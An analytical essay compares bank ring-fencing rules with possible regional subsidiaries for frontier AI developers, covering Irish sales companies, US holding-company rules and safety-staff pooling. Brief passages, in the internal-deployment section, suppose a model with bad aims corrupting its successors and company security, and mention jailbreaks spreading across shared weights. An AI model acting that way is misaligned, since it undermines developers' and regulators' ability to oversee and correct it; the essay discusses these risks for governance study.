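# Ring-fencing AI developers into regional subsidiaries: effects on safety oversight

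## What a ring-fenced subsidiary is and how AI developers are organised now

In banking regulation, ring-fencing means requiring a bank to keep part of its business in a separate company with its own money, so that trouble elsewhere in the group cannot use up its funds and the authorities can inspect, sell or close it by itself. Several governments adopted such rules after the 2008 financial crisis. A similar rule for AI developers, the companies that train the most advanced models, would require a firm such as OpenAI or Anthropic to hold, for example, its European business in a European company that could operate without its American parent. No country currently requires this, and nobody seems to have published a detailed proposal for it. Any estimate of its effects on safety oversight therefore has to rely on the banks' record and on how AI companies work now.

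### Parents, subsidiaries and branches

Suppose a bank called Alder, headquartered in Toronto, wants to take deposits and make loans in Portugal. It can open a branch in Lisbon, which is legally part of the Toronto company. The branch has no capital of its own, Portuguese depositors have a claim on the whole of Alder, and if Alder fails, the branch fails at the same time. The Portuguese authority (the host regulator) depends heavily on what the Canadian authority (the home regulator) knows and does.

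Alder, a Toronto bank, can also set up a subsidiary, Alder Portugal, a separate legal company whose shares Alder owns. Suppose the parent puts in €80 million, and Alder Portugal collects €920 million in deposits and lends out the full €1 billion. The €80 million is its capital. If borrowers default on €50 million, the capital shrinks to €30 million and depositors lose nothing. If they default on €100 million, the capital is gone and the remaining €20 million of losses falls on depositors, or on whoever insures them. Because of limited liability, the parent loses its €80 million but owes nothing more unless it has given a guarantee. Likewise, if the parent goes bankrupt, its creditors can take the shares in Alder Portugal but cannot simply seize the Portuguese loans.

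An ordinary subsidiary can still depend heavily on its parent. Alder Portugal might lend €700 million of its €1 billion back to Toronto, keep its records on Toronto's computers and employ only one compliance officer. If Toronto then failed, the Portuguese company would hold a large claim on a bankrupt parent and have no access to its own records. A ring-fenced subsidiary is one that the law requires to hold capital against its own risks, limit its lending to the rest of its group, and be able to keep running, or close in good order, without the parent.

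A ring-fence can separate a company's business by territory or by activity. The US rule that requires large foreign banks to put their US subsidiaries under one separately capitalised US holding company is territorial. Britain's regime, in force since 2019, is based on activity and requires the biggest banks to keep ordinary households' deposits apart from investment banking, even where both take place in London. Regional subsidiaries for AI developers would be territorial, with a developer's European business, for example, placed in a European company. An activity fence might instead separate running a public chatbot from training the next model, in whatever country either takes place. Some of the worries behind ring-fencing AI developers, especially about what happens inside research labs, would fit an activity fence better.

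### Three grades of local presence

A government that wants a foreign firm to have a local presence can ask for much less than a ring-fenced subsidiary. Its possible demands can be sorted into three grades.

1. A local contact or representative. The foreign firm names somebody in the territory who receives letters, keeps documents and answers questions. This can be an outside law firm that owns no part of the business.
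2. A local operating company with a licence and responsible staff. The firm must do its local business through a company incorporated there. The regulator can refuse or withdraw the licence, and named managers answer to it. The company may still lean on its parent for money, technology and most decisions.
3. A ring-fenced subsidiary. The local company must also hold its own capital and be able to run, or be closed, without the parent.

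The EU's AI Act goes no further than grade 1. Article 54 (reproduced at artificialintelligenceact.eu) requires a provider from outside the EU to appoint an authorised representative by written mandate before it puts a general-purpose AI model on the European market. The representative checks that the provider has drawn up the required technical documentation and met its other duties, keeps a copy of that documentation for ten years, provides information on a reasoned request, and cooperates with the AI Office, the European Commission's supervisor for such models. The AI Office may address the representative in addition to the provider or instead of it. Models with public weights and a free and open-source licence are exempt unless they pose systemic risks. The article does not require capital, a licence, local servers or local engineers.

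A representative who has reason to think that the provider is breaking its obligations must end the mandate and tell the AI Office why. The office therefore loses its local contact just as it receives a warning. It can still act against the provider directly, because it has had powers over model providers, wherever they are based, since 2 August 2026, according to the law-firm blog WSGR Data Advisor.

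The obligation existed in EU law before the AI Act. Friedl (2025) traces it through the GDPR (the EU's data protection law), the Digital Services Act, the Medical Devices Regulation and other EU laws, and notes that the AI Act also applies it to foreign providers of high-risk AI systems. In all of these laws its purpose is to provide an accessible point of contact, which is a much smaller aim than a bank regulator has when it requires a subsidiary.

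### The parts of an AI developer

An AI developer has different parts from a bank. Larkfield, Inc., an invented example, is a company in San Francisco that trains a family of large models. It owns all the shares of Larkfield Ireland Ltd in Dublin, which signs the contracts with customers in Europe.

Training costs the most, and the parent, Larkfield, Inc., does all of it in very large data centres that it often rents rather than owns. OpenAI spent $19.18 billion on research and development in 2025, up from $7.81 billion the year before, and more than $10 billion of the 2025 figure went on services from Microsoft, according to RTTNews' *OpenAI revenue surges to $13 bln but losses continue to mount*.

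Training produces the weights, the numbers that make up the finished model, and anyone with a copy can run it. The comparison with banking is weaker here, because a bank cannot hold the same euro of capital in both Lisbon and Toronto, but Larkfield, Inc. could give Dublin a complete copy of the weights and still have its own. The main drawback of a second copy is security, since thieves would have a second place to try to steal the weights.

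Safety testing usually happens at headquarters too, since the people who trained the model understand it best and hold the unfinished versions. Developers also use their own models internally, including some they have not released. Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan's *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025) argues that if a model develops dangerous properties, it will probably do so during training. It adds that some risks have little to do with any particular model, such as a foreign state stealing an algorithmic secret or a badly vetted employee sabotaging the firm's internal safety systems. It therefore proposes regulating the company that develops the models, or in some cases a closely related group of companies. On this account, most of what a safety regulator should worry about at Larkfield happens in San Francisco, and Larkfield Ireland would learn of it secondhand.

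Inference, the running of a trained model to answer requests, is more mobile. It can happen wherever there are suitable chips and a copy of the weights, and the developers' practice varies. In OpenAI's *Data residency and inference residency for ChatGPT*, the company offers eligible business and university customers a guarantee that the chips handling their content sit in a chosen region: Europe, the United States or the United Arab Emirates. Routing, authentication and some document processing may still take place elsewhere. The Emirati version also does less, with only two models in ChatGPT and no image generation. Anthropic's *Data residency* describes a narrower choice for customers of the company's own programming interface. Requests run anywhere in the world by default, or only in the United States for 10% more, and there is no European setting. (Cloud companies that resell Anthropic's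 models have their own regional arrangements.)

If OpenAI's European option runs the model on chips in Europe, a copy of the weights must be on machines there, at least while the model is running. This does not mean that the Irish company controls the copy or could keep using it if OpenAI in San Francisco objected.

Developers have moved only sales into local companies, along with the billing, customer support and legal work that go with it.

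### What the Irish companies do

OpenAI incorporated OpenAI Ireland Limited in March 2023. According to The Currency's *What we know from OpenAI's first year doing business in Ireland*, the company began as OpenAI's EU representative for data protection law, a grade 1 job, and started providing services directly to EU users on 15 February 2024. The change did not require a licence. OpenAI's *Terms of Use updates* told users in the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway) and Switzerland that they would have a new contracting party. Under OpenAI's *Europe Terms of Use*, British users still contract with the American company, OpenAI OpCo, LLC, which is registered in Delaware.

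Consumers in the EEA and Switzerland contract with Anthropic Ireland, Limited, and Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) state that its affiliates are not parties to the contract. Under Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, business customers in those countries and in Britain also contract with the Irish company, subject to Irish law and arbitration in Dublin. Everyone else contracts with the American company, Anthropic, PBC. A French firm that sends requests to Claude, Anthropic's model, through Anthropic's own interface can therefore have a contract with the Irish company while the computing happens on another continent.

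The Irish companies that contract with European users also carry regulatory duties. Both developers' privacy policies name them as the data controllers for those users, which makes them legally responsible for how personal data is used. According to the monitoring service ConductAtlas (2026), OpenAI's clause covers the EEA and Switzerland, and Anthropic's also covers the UK. OpenAI Ireland publishes the content moderation report required by the Digital Services Act. OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* covers ChatGPT, its search function and the video generator Sora, among other services, and records that the company received no orders from EU member states to act against illegal content that year. OpenAI's *Law Enforcement Policy* (2024) required police forces to send their requests to whichever OpenAI company served the user.

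None of this required the companies to choose Dublin, and data protection law is probably much of the reason they did. Under the GDPR, a firm with its main establishment in one EU country deals chiefly with that country's data protection authority. When Anthropic opened its Irish office in 2024, a spokesman told the Business Post that the company hoped Ireland would be its "lead establishment" in the EU (*Anthropic follows rival OpenAI with Irish operation*).

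OpenAI Ireland's audited *Abridged Financial Statements* for 2024 show how much of a company stands behind these contracts. It had one share, worth €1, net assets of €441,963 (roughly what a bank regulator would call its capital), and an average of 17 employees, including directors. Its parent paid it on a cost-plus basis, meaning its expenses and a margin on top. The terms of use call it the provider of the service, but in the accounts it acted "as an agent" in contracts with customers, so it did not count their full payments as its own revenue. Accounting categories do not settle legal responsibility, but the company described in the accounts looks more like a sales office than a firm that runs a chatbot.

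OpenAI Ireland's balance sheet resembles the hollow version of Alder Portugal. The company had assets of about €129 million, including €127.2 million that other OpenAI companies owed it, and it owed the group €100.9 million. Its largest outside debt was €27 million in VAT, but it had less than €0.9 million in the bank. If the rest of the group had stopped paying, it could not have met its tax bill. Bank ring-fencing rules exist to prevent exactly this arrangement, but there is nothing improper in it here, and multinationals commonly run their foreign sales companies this way. Deloitte gave the accounts a clean audit opinion.

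The figures are also old for such a fast-growing business, although they were still the latest accounts listed in OpenAI Ireland's entry in the Bundestag lobby register (2026) on 5 August 2026. The Irish operations have certainly grown since. OpenAI has chosen a building in the Dublin docklands as its new EU hub, according to The Irish Times' *ChatGPT maker OpenAI selects Dublin docklands offices for new EU hub* (2026). Anthropic is adding 200 jobs in Ireland by 2027, which would bring its staff there close to 300, the Irish broadcaster RTÉ reports. The new posts are in engineering, sales, finance, legal and compliance, and operations, and IDA Ireland's *Anthropic announces 200 new jobs in Ireland* attributes the expansion to demand from European businesses. Some of the engineers may well work on safety, but the announcement does not list safety research or model training among the roles.

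The Irish companies thus partly resemble grade 2, since they are local operating companies, but they lack the licence and the managers answerable to an AI regulator. The developers also chose this structure voluntarily. OpenAI's consumer terms let it transfer its obligations to any affiliate, and Anthropic's commercial terms give it a similar right. Either could move its European customers to another group company, much as OpenAI moved its own to Dublin in 2024. A grade 2 law would remove that freedom and require a licence.

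Grade 3 would require far more. Larkfield Ireland would need capital in proportion to the harm its services might do, held in assets other than debts owed by its parent. It would also need servers under its own contracts, a copy of the weights or a licence to them that would survive the parent's bankruptcy, and staff able to run the model and repair its safety filters without help. Even then, it could only keep serving the models it already had. Larkfield, Inc. would still spend the billions of dollars a year needed to train new ones.

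## The case for requiring local, separately capitalised subsidiaries

Bank regulators made the fullest case for ring-fenced subsidiaries after 2008, fearing that a parent would stop supporting its foreign business when that business most needed help. The closest parallel for AI developers came in June 2026, when European officials complained about relying on models that Washington can cut off, but they did not demand separately capitalised companies.

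### Lehman's London company

Lehman Brothers, a New York investment bank, did most of its European trading through a London subsidiary, Lehman Brothers International (Europe), which was solid on paper. The Financial Services Authority, then Britain's financial regulator, had authorised it and supervised it. *Witness Statement of Steven Anthony Pearson* (Pearson, 2008), given to the High Court by one of the company's administrators, the accountants who ran it for its creditors after it failed, reports that in November 2007 it had about $6 billion of shareholders' funds, more than $450 billion of assets and a pre-tax profit of over $1.4 billion for the year.

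The London company did not control its own bank accounts, however. Lehman's US parent ran a single treasury for the whole group. It made and received payments through its own accounts and sent each company the cash it needed each trading day. Most of the London staff were on loan from a sister company, which also supplied the offices and computer systems.

On the afternoon of Sunday 14 September 2008, the directors of Lehman Brothers' London company met their prospective administrators for the first time. At 11 p.m. the New York parent told them that it would send no more cash to any company in the group and was preparing to file for bankruptcy. At 7.56 the next morning a judge put the London company into administration.

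According to The Treasurer's *Lehman Bankruptcy* (2011), New York had withheld $3 billion from London that Sunday, and Tony Lomas, another of the administrators, spent his first 48 hours raising $100 million, partly to pay the staff. Lehman Live, an online system that many clients used to track their holdings, shut down immediately, along with many other functions that the group's companies shared. The administrators also went to court over $8 billion that had gone from London to the New York treasury, according to a trade-press report, *PWC sues Lehman Bros over European funds removal*. On 15 September, according to the same report, Japan's regulator moved to stop Lehman taking the remaining assets out of its Japanese unit.

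Lehman's London business was a separate company with a local regulator and billions in capital, yet it lasted about nine hours once its parent withdrew. It may not have been short of assets. By 2011 Lomas thought that creditors could get back more than 100 pence in the pound if every open dispute was settled in the company's favour. But it lacked cash and working systems. A rule requiring only a local company with its own capital would have left the business much as it was.

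### Tarullo's argument

In *Regulation of Foreign Banking Organizations* (2012), Daniel Tarullo, then a US Federal Reserve governor, drew the lesson for foreign banks in America. Until then, he explained, the United States had generally let these banks choose their own legal structure, relying on home regulators to supervise each group as a whole and on parent companies to support their American operations.

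That worked tolerably well while foreign banks' US branches mostly borrowed from their parents and lent to American and home-country businesses. In the decade before the crisis, the branches began raising short-term dollars in American markets and sending them abroad, a net total of more than $600 billion by 2008 according to the Federal Reserve's *Enhanced Prudential Standards for Bank Holding Companies and Foreign Banking Organizations* (2014). By about 2011, foreign banks also owned five of the ten largest US broker-dealers, which trade securities for themselves and their clients. A panic at any of these could hurt American markets, but American supervisors saw only part of each bank's business.

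Tarullo accepted that a bank gains from managing its money centrally in good times. In a crisis, though, the authorities where the group keeps that money have every reason to hold on to it. He cited Lehman and the Icelandic banks, whose cash and capital were trapped in their home countries. Powers to wind up a bank also stop at national borders, so "while internationally active banks live globally, they may well die locally". He also doubted that home governments would still rescue their banks' foreign operations.

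He considered judging each foreign bank case by case instead. The Federal Reserve would then have had to keep assessing every home country's rules and every group's finances. It would have intruded constantly on the home regulator and still been unable to order changes at the parent. A regulator in Brussels that tried to judge a San Francisco AI laboratory through its local sales office would have much the same problem. The EU's AI Office has one advantage, which is that its powers reach the foreign provider itself.

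Tarullo conceded that local buffers might raise costs and make a bank less flexible. His plan was milder than full ring-fencing because it let foreign banks keep their branches and did not cap what their US operations could lend to the rest of the group. He added that banks with more decentralised finances had been less exposed when cross-border funding markets seized up.

The banks' favourite objection was "Balkanization", meaning that the rules would split global banking into national compartments. Tarullo (2014), in *Regulating Large Foreign Banking Organizations*, replied that the EU had applied capital rules to foreign banks' local subsidiaries for more than a decade before the crisis. He added that host countries ring-fence anyway. Without protection in place beforehand, they seize assets mid-crisis, the worst moment for the bank, as Japan did with Lehman. A host therefore needed "some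 assurance beyond mere words", because a parent may be unable to keep a promise it made in good faith in calm times. This is the best part of his case. If hosts ring-fence anyway, the choice is between rules that everybody can plan for and sudden restrictions in a crisis. His argument was still a prediction, since the American buffers did not yet exist.

### The 2014 rule

The Federal Reserve adopted its rule in February 2014. From July 2016, a foreign bank with at least $50 billion of US assets outside its branches had to put nearly all its US subsidiaries under a single US intermediate holding company. The first draft set the threshold at $10 billion. One aim was to stop large banks from arranging their US companies to escape US capital rules, as a few had done.

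The announcement by the Federal Reserve (2014) and the current text of the rule, reproduced at CustomsMobile, give the main terms:

- The holding company must be incorporated in the United States, with a board that has the same powers as an American company's board.
- It must generally meet the capital standards that apply to American bank holding companies, submit capital plans and pass through regular stress tests.
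- It must keep enough cash, or assets it can quickly sell, in the United States to cover 30 days of outflows in a crisis. Foreign banks' branches must hold enough for 14 days.
- Its board must have a risk committee that meets at least quarterly and keeps full records. At least one member must not have worked for the group in the previous three years. The bank must also appoint a US chief risk officer.
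- The Federal Reserve may inspect the holding company and each of its subsidiaries.

The threshold for forming the company is still $50 billion, according to eCFR, the US government's online edition of its regulations, although many of the accompanying standards now start at $100 billion. Jones Day's *US Banking Agencies Propose Sweeping Overhaul of Capital Framework* (2026) describes US regulators' proposals that year to change how these companies calculate their capital. The proposals keep the structure.

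The Federal Reserve wanted a single company so that supervisors could apply one set of rules to it and, if the parent failed, the authorities could sell it or take it over as a unit. The company could also serve as the American counterpart if the home authority ran the rescue. Some critics suggested that the Federal Reserve ask home regulators for more information instead, but it answered that information alone would not let it apply consistent standards. Others objected to the expense of complying, which one estimated at $100 million to $250 million initially and a further $25 million to $50 million a year. The Federal Reserve agreed that costs might rise somewhat, but argued that a bank in trouble in several countries at once would be less likely to have to choose which of its operations to save if each already had its own money.

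### An AI version

Tarullo and the Federal Reserve were writing about banks, not AI. What follows extends the banking rules to AI developers by analogy, using an invented developer, Larkfield, Inc., and its sales company, Larkfield Ireland, as the example.

A host country can control foreign companies by requiring them to get permission to operate. Since 1991, after fraud brought down the Bank of Credit and Commerce International, foreign banks have needed the Federal Reserve's approval to open a US branch. The EU could likewise require Larkfield to do all its European business through Larkfield Ireland, which would need a licence from the AI Office before offering a new model. The regulator could then ask for safety test results before the launch and refuse the licence if they were poor, whereas a fine comes after the harm. A licence doesn't require separate capital, so this argument supports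 the weaker grade 2 requirement equally well.

The requirement would also make specific people answerable for the company. Larkfield Ireland would have a board with real powers, an outsider on its risk committee and a European chief risk officer, whereas the EU now requires only an authorised representative. Directors with legal duties in Dublin would have a strong personal reason to put awkward questions to the parent company in San Francisco. The parent might not answer them, or might answer too late. Lehman's London directors also ran a regulated company, and they did not get the news from New York until 11 p.m.

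Larkfield Ireland would also have to keep its own records, including logs of what the model did for European customers, incident reports and safety test results. If these existed only on the parent's systems, the regulator could lose access to them as quickly as Lehman's clients lost access to Lehman Live. European bodies already have trouble getting information from American developers. *Why we have six months to regulate the AI* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CEPS, complains that the EU's cybersecurity agency spent weeks asking Anthropic for access to Mythos, a model with powerful hacking abilities. However, it proposes an AI Office that can test such abilities itself, and does not mention subsidiaries.

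A subsidiary would also need its own cash. Suppose Larkfield Ireland spends €2 million a day on computing and staff and its customers pay it €1.5 million a day. To last 30 days without its parent, it would need €15 million in cash held outside the group. British regulators adopted a stricter test after Lehman. According to Tarullo, a foreign bank's London subsidiary generally has to assume that its foreign affiliates pay it nothing while it pays them everything it owes. OpenAI Ireland owed large sums to the rest of the group, was owed large sums by it, and had very little cash at the end of 2024. It would have failed such a test if those debts had fallen due during it. A subsidiary would need further capital to compensate people harmed by a model, and the right amount would be much harder to calculate.

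The last element is the power to stop a deployment without another government's consent. If Larkfield Ireland held the licence, ran the servers and employed the people who operated them, the AI Office could order it to withdraw a model and enforce the order locally. The analogy with banking is weaker here. A bank's host regulator mostly wants the local company to survive its parent, which is why it requires the capital and the 30 days of cash. A safety regulator facing a dangerous model wants the service to end, and turning off a server takes little capital. The case for separate capital in AI therefore rests mainly on compensating victims and keeping useful services running, and much less on the regulator's ability to halt a model.

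### Access that a foreign government can end

Keeping services running became a live political issue in Europe on 12 June 2026, when Anthropic suspended two of its strongest models worldwide after an order from the US government. The European Commission warned that such controls "should not be discriminatory" (Euronews, *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns*, 2026). The next day, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technological sovereignty, called for the swift adoption of measures to make the EU less dependent on foreign technology (Xinhua, *EU official says Europe not security risk after U.S. AI access cut*, 2026).

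Virkkunen worried that a developer's own government might forbid it to serve Europe even if the developer was willing, much as Tarullo feared that a parent bank would be unable to help its foreign operations. CEPS stressed that Europe had no say in the decision. The Austrian government came closest to asking for a local presence when it urged the EU at the end of June to explore hosting Anthropic (Abdullahi, 2026, *Austria Urges EU to Explore Hosting Anthropic After US AI Access Restrictions*). Hosting is much looser than ring-fencing, since a company can move offices or servers to Europe without setting aside capital there.

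Other European leaders were milder. According to Hürriyet Daily News' *EU chief says Europe, US need to be 'strong partners in AI'*, Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, told a G7 meeting on 17 June that the EU and the United States should be "strong partners in AI". She said that both sides used each other's trusted technology and that both would gain if their citizens and companies could safely use the best models. On this view, Europe should seek an agreement with Washington, and a separate company in Dublin would add little.

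It is also unclear how much a European subsidiary could do in practice. *Anthropic's EU Hearing Exposes a New AI Risk*, a blog post by the compliance firm Captain Compliance about the European Parliament's questioning of Anthropic in July, points out that a model running in Frankfurt may still depend on an American parent, on weights the parent controls and on updates from abroad. The post argues that the EU can set conditions for a model on its market but may not be able to make an American company keep supplying it against a US order. A ring-fenced subsidiary would help only if it had its own copy of the weights and the right to keep using them, and the US government could try to block that by forbidding the parent to send the weights.

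## The case for supervising the developer as one group

The main argument against regional ring-fencing is that one supervisor should see the whole firm, and the firm should be free to send its people wherever a problem occurs. Larkfield, for example, trains and tests its models in San Francisco, so a regulator might supervise it better there than through Larkfield Ireland. Economists and bankers have made a similar argument against dividing up banks' capital. That argument depends heavily on whether governments keep their promises to share capital.

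### What a regional regulator would miss

Larkfield's riskiest system may be one that no customer can use. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) explains why a developer's own use of its models can be more dangerous than its public service. Employees often work with "helpful-only" versions, which will comply with any request and may be able to run code on company servers, start training runs and call on other models. A public chatbot draws complaints, press reports and independent tests, but outsiders see nothing of how a company uses its models internally. Internal use also comes earlier, and the models a company uses in its research today affect what it can release next year.

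A subsidiary in Dublin would do little to help regulators oversee models that a developer uses only internally. Developers that have signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models must give the AI Office a detailed report when they put a model on the market. For a model that stays inside the company, according to Kwon and Casper, the office mainly gets a general description of the developer's safety procedures, plus reports of serious incidents. California's and New York's laws require large developers to send a confidential summary of internal risks every quarter, but give neither state an independent way to check it. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026), a guide for developers' safety teams, recommends a risk report whenever a company starts using a substantially more capable or riskier model internally. The people who could write that report and the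 evidence needed to check it would be in San Francisco.

Combinations of systems can also be dangerous. Ball and Ramakrishnan imagine a developer with a very capable agent that has no secret knowledge of biological weapons, and a much weaker model that has such knowledge. The two together could be far more dangerous than either alone, and a regulator who inspected only the models on sale in Dublin might see just one of them. A model with bad aims might also help build its successors or monitor the company's security, and so spread the fault to everything the company makes. Bank regulators faced a similar problem with BCCI, which had divided its business between countries so that no supervisor saw all of it.

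### Regulating the company instead of its models

In a paper published by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Ball and Ramakrishnan propose that the law apply to the company. Their sample wording covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion, an illustrative figure, on advanced AI research and development in the previous year, or plans to in the current one. OpenAI's spending would be many times that threshold, but its small Irish company's would be far below it, so a rule of this kind has to count the whole group's spending.

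Supporters of supervising the whole developer object to rules based on models because nobody has found a technical property that reliably identifies the dangerous ones. SB 1047, a Californian bill that the governor vetoed in September 2024, would have covered models that took more than 10^26 calculations to train. That same month OpenAI released o1-mini, a small model that outperformed many of the largest at coding and mathematics. The bill would almost certainly have missed it. The law could instead target dangerous properties directly, but then developers would have a reason not to look for them. A threshold based on the developer's spending avoids both problems. It also directs the few officials who understand the technology to the five or ten American firms at the frontier.

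Requirements on the group could be light or heavy. Ball and Ramakrishnan mention regular disclosure of new capabilities, independent auditors, a chief risk officer who reports to the board and, at the strictest, inspections as close as those at nuclear power plants. The only requirement they firmly support is some form of transparency. The chief risk officer would be responsible for the entire group, unlike the US risk officers that the Federal Reserve requires of foreign banks.

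They admit that a rule for the biggest spenders would miss dangerous models from smaller firms if such abilities became cheap to develop, and have no good answer to this. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model capability gains*, add that company-level rules struggle with models whose weights are public, that licensing can protect established firms from competition, and that compliance can become a paperwork exercise. Most of them work at Google DeepMind, which such rules would cover, but they still regard regulating companies as a foundation for other measures. Regional subsidiaries would not solve any of these problems either.

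The Carnegie proposal is written for American lawmakers, whose regulators are in the same country as the laboratories. For Europeans, a single supervisor would in practice mean an American one. Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, suggests a compromise modelled on banking. Each jurisdiction's own coordinator (the AI Office in the EU) would collect reports on developers' internal systems in a common format and recognise its counterparts' work. The most important laboratories would face stricter requirements based on their overall footprint. Mehta would start with a voluntary pilot. The coordinators would still need to trust one another in a crisis, and research on banks suggests that this is difficult.

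### Why bank regulators refuse to share

The usual case for running a global bank as one group is that its parts rarely all run short of money to the same degree. *Bank Resolution and the Structure of Global Banks* (Bolton and Oehmke, 2019) uses a mathematical model to compare two ways of handling a failing bank. In a "single point of entry" resolution, one parent company holds the money that absorbs losses and passes it to whichever subsidiary needs it. In a "multiple point of entry" resolution, a holding company in each country has its own money, and the authorities split the bank along national lines.

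Suppose Alder, the Toronto bank, has a Canadian subsidiary as well as its Portuguese one. In a bad year each brings in €20 million, and one of them brings in another €10 million, but nobody knows in advance which. If each must survive alone, it can count on only €20 million. If the one that gets the extra cash gives half of it to the other, each can count on €25 million and needs about €5 million less capital to do the same business. The group also stays together and keeps its shared computers and cash management. Bolton and Oehmke show that the single parent is the better arrangement when one regulator looks after both countries.

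National regulators can spoil it before the crisis or during it. A regulator who expects to be the donor much more often than the recipient may refuse to join at all. One who did join may change its mind. Suppose the extra €10 million turns up in Portugal, which has agreed to send €5 million to Canada. No treaty forces it to. The Portuguese regulator, if it cares only about Portugal, will send the money only if

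Δ/2 ≤ (1 − λ)pV

where Δ is the extra cash, pV is the expected future value of the Portuguese business inside the group, and λ is the fraction of that value that would survive a break-up. If pV is €40 million and λ is 0.8, a break-up would cost Portugal €8 million, so it pays. If λ is 0.95, a break-up would cost only €2 million, and Portugal keeps the cash. The Canadian subsidiary then fails for want of capital that it had left out because it expected help, and the choice is between a chaotic liquidation and a bailout. More countries make this harder, because the lucky subsidiary has to give away more. With ten, it must hand over nine-tenths of its extra cash.

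Bolton and Oehmke therefore recommend a mixture, in which the group shares only as much as each regulator would still be willing to send in a crisis. If a break-up costs €2 million, Alder would plan for a transfer of €2 million and keep about €3 million more capital in each country than under full sharing. The right mixture varies from bank to bank. HSBC, whose subsidiaries were fairly independent, planned in 2015 to break up along subsidiary lines. JPMorgan Chase planned in 2017 for only its parent to fail, but still assumed that foreign regulators would restrict some transfers.

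In *Common Deposit Insurance, Cross-Border Banks and Welfare*, Lóránth, Segura and Zeng (2026) model national authorities that keep a bank's money at home because each country's deposit insurance fund protects its own depositors. A common fund removes that motive, but it can also make banks more careless when the economy is fairly safe, because a troubled subsidiary can expect help from a healthy one.

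This logic only partly fits an AI developer, because the condition above assumes that both countries lose equally from a split. Cut off from its parent, Larkfield Ireland would soon be selling outdated models, so a break-up would destroy most of its value. The parent could manage without Dublin much more easily than Dublin could manage without it, so fear of a break-up would restrain Brussels but hardly restrain Washington. The American order of June 2026 that led Anthropic to suspend two models worldwide also suggests that Washington would feel little restraint, although the order had nothing to do with a failing company.

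### Ervin's estimate

Wilson Ervin, then a vice chairman at Credit Suisse, tried to measure the benefit of sharing capital in a 2017 working paper, which he summarised in Brookings' *Understanding 'ring-fencing' and how it could make banking riskier*. He simulated a bank with four equal divisions under a wide range of economic conditions and counted a failure whenever capital fell below a minimum. If every division had to stand alone, failure was about five times as likely as when capital could move freely. If the collapse of one division could also bring down the others, failure was about 15 times as likely. Ervin blamed "misallocation risk", meaning that a bank can have enough money in total but be unable to move it where it is needed in time.

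The first country to ring-fence its local subsidiary gains, because the subsidiary has its own reserve and can still draw on the group's. Other countries then have a reason to do the same, and once they all have, every one of them is worse off. Ervin compared this to a prisoner's dilemma in which the regulators can talk to each other, and he proposed that they reduce ring-fencing together. Since 2008 large banks have had to issue debt that the authorities can convert into new capital if the bank fails. Ervin thought that placing some of this debt with local subsidiaries in advance could reassure host countries.

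Credit Suisse had a large American business and would have gained from looser rules. The multiples also depend on Ervin's assumptions, and he acknowledged that better models might halve them. More importantly, he compared banks with the same total capital, but a regulator can make fenced banks hold more. That costs money but removes some of the extra risk. Research on Britain's ring-fence by Thanassoulis, of Warwick Business School, found that lenders saw the fenced groups as safer and that the groups' other subsidiaries suffered little. However, Britain's fence separates activities rather than countries.

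### A pool of safety specialists

In a safety emergency, an AI developer would probably need to move expert staff more than cash. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Larkfield serves two regions, America and Europe. Each region needs 20 safety specialists for routine work and another 80 during a crisis, and each has a 10% chance of a crisis in a given year. Larkfield can afford 120 specialists, either in one pool or in two fenced teams of 60.

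The pool can handle one crisis exactly, with 100 people in the troubled region and 20 in the other. A fenced team of 60 cannot handle any crisis, even while some of its colleagues across the fence have little to do. The chance of a shortage somewhere depends on how the crises are related:

| | Pool of 120 | Two teams of 60 |
|---|---|---|
| Crises are independent | 1% | 19% |
| Crises always come together and need separate fixes | 10% | 10% |
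| Crises always come together and one fix serves both | 0% | 10% |

If crises are independent, the pool fails only when both regions have one at once, a probability of 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%. The fenced arrangement fails if either region has a crisis, a probability of 1 − 0.9 × 0.9, or 19%. If crises always coincide and each needs its own 80 people, Larkfield needs 200 specialists but has only 120, so both arrangements fail. If the same 80 people can fix the problem for both regions, the pool has enough people, because the other 40 can do the routine work. Each fenced team can spare only 40 people, so neither can fix the problem alone.

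If both regions are in crisis at once with probability q, the pool falls short with probability q and the fenced teams with probability 20% − q. The pool's advantage therefore shrinks steadily between the first two rows, but because q can't be more than 10%, the pool never falls short more often than the fenced teams.

A European regulator would still care how a shortage is divided between regions. When crises in America and Europe coincide and need separate fixes, a pool run from San Francisco might assign 100 people to America's problem and 20 to Europe's, leaving Europe 80 people short. With its own fenced team, Europe would have been only 40 short. The total shortage is the same either way, but Europe may reasonably prefer the fence. Over many years, the pool leaves Europe better off on average only if San Francisco sends full help in more than half of Europe's crises. A promise to pool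 staff is about as reliable as the Portuguese regulator's promise to send cash.

### The same weights everywhere

A user in Chicago who finds a way past a model's safety training can publish it, and it will probably work in Lisbon that afternoon because both cities use the same weights. Goemans and colleagues use the term monoculture for the danger that a few models become dominant and their subtle flaws turn up everywhere. Mehta points out that a trick that works on one laboratory's system may work on similar systems elsewhere, so the danger may extend beyond one company. The pool looks best when crises are independent, an assumption that fits local trouble, such as a break-in at one data centre, a failure in one language or an attempt to manipulate a regional election, better than it fits failures in the model itself.

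If the flaw is in the weights, Larkfield can retrain the model or write a new filter once and send the fix to every region. The table's last row is therefore probably the closest to a serious flaw in a widely used model. The pool does better there because two separate teams would duplicate the work.

The loss depends on how strict the ring-fence is. If the two teams of 60 may work together, they have exactly the 80 spare people needed. A law could keep capital and records in Dublin and still let engineers on both sides of the Atlantic work on the same fix, as long as it let them exchange code and confidential findings. A law that confined staff to local work, or stopped them sharing what they knew, would make the 10% in the last row an actual loss.

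Some emergency work is always local, such as warning hospitals, answering the AI Office or checking that a fix works in Portuguese. Suppose that 50 of the 80 people can work on a common fix but each region also needs 30 of its own. The pool then needs 150 specialists and is 30 short, while two teams that cannot cooperate are 80 short in total. Pooling reduces the shortage, but Larkfield needs more people either way.

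The example also assumes that specialists are interchangeable and that their fixes work. A separate European team might notice a flaw that headquarters had missed or was slow to look for, although independent auditors or the AI Office's own testers could do that without a subsidiary. When every region receives the same fix, a mistake in it also reaches all of them at once. A regional team with the power to delay an update could keep the older version running in Europe until somebody found the mistake, which would help if the older version was less dangerous.

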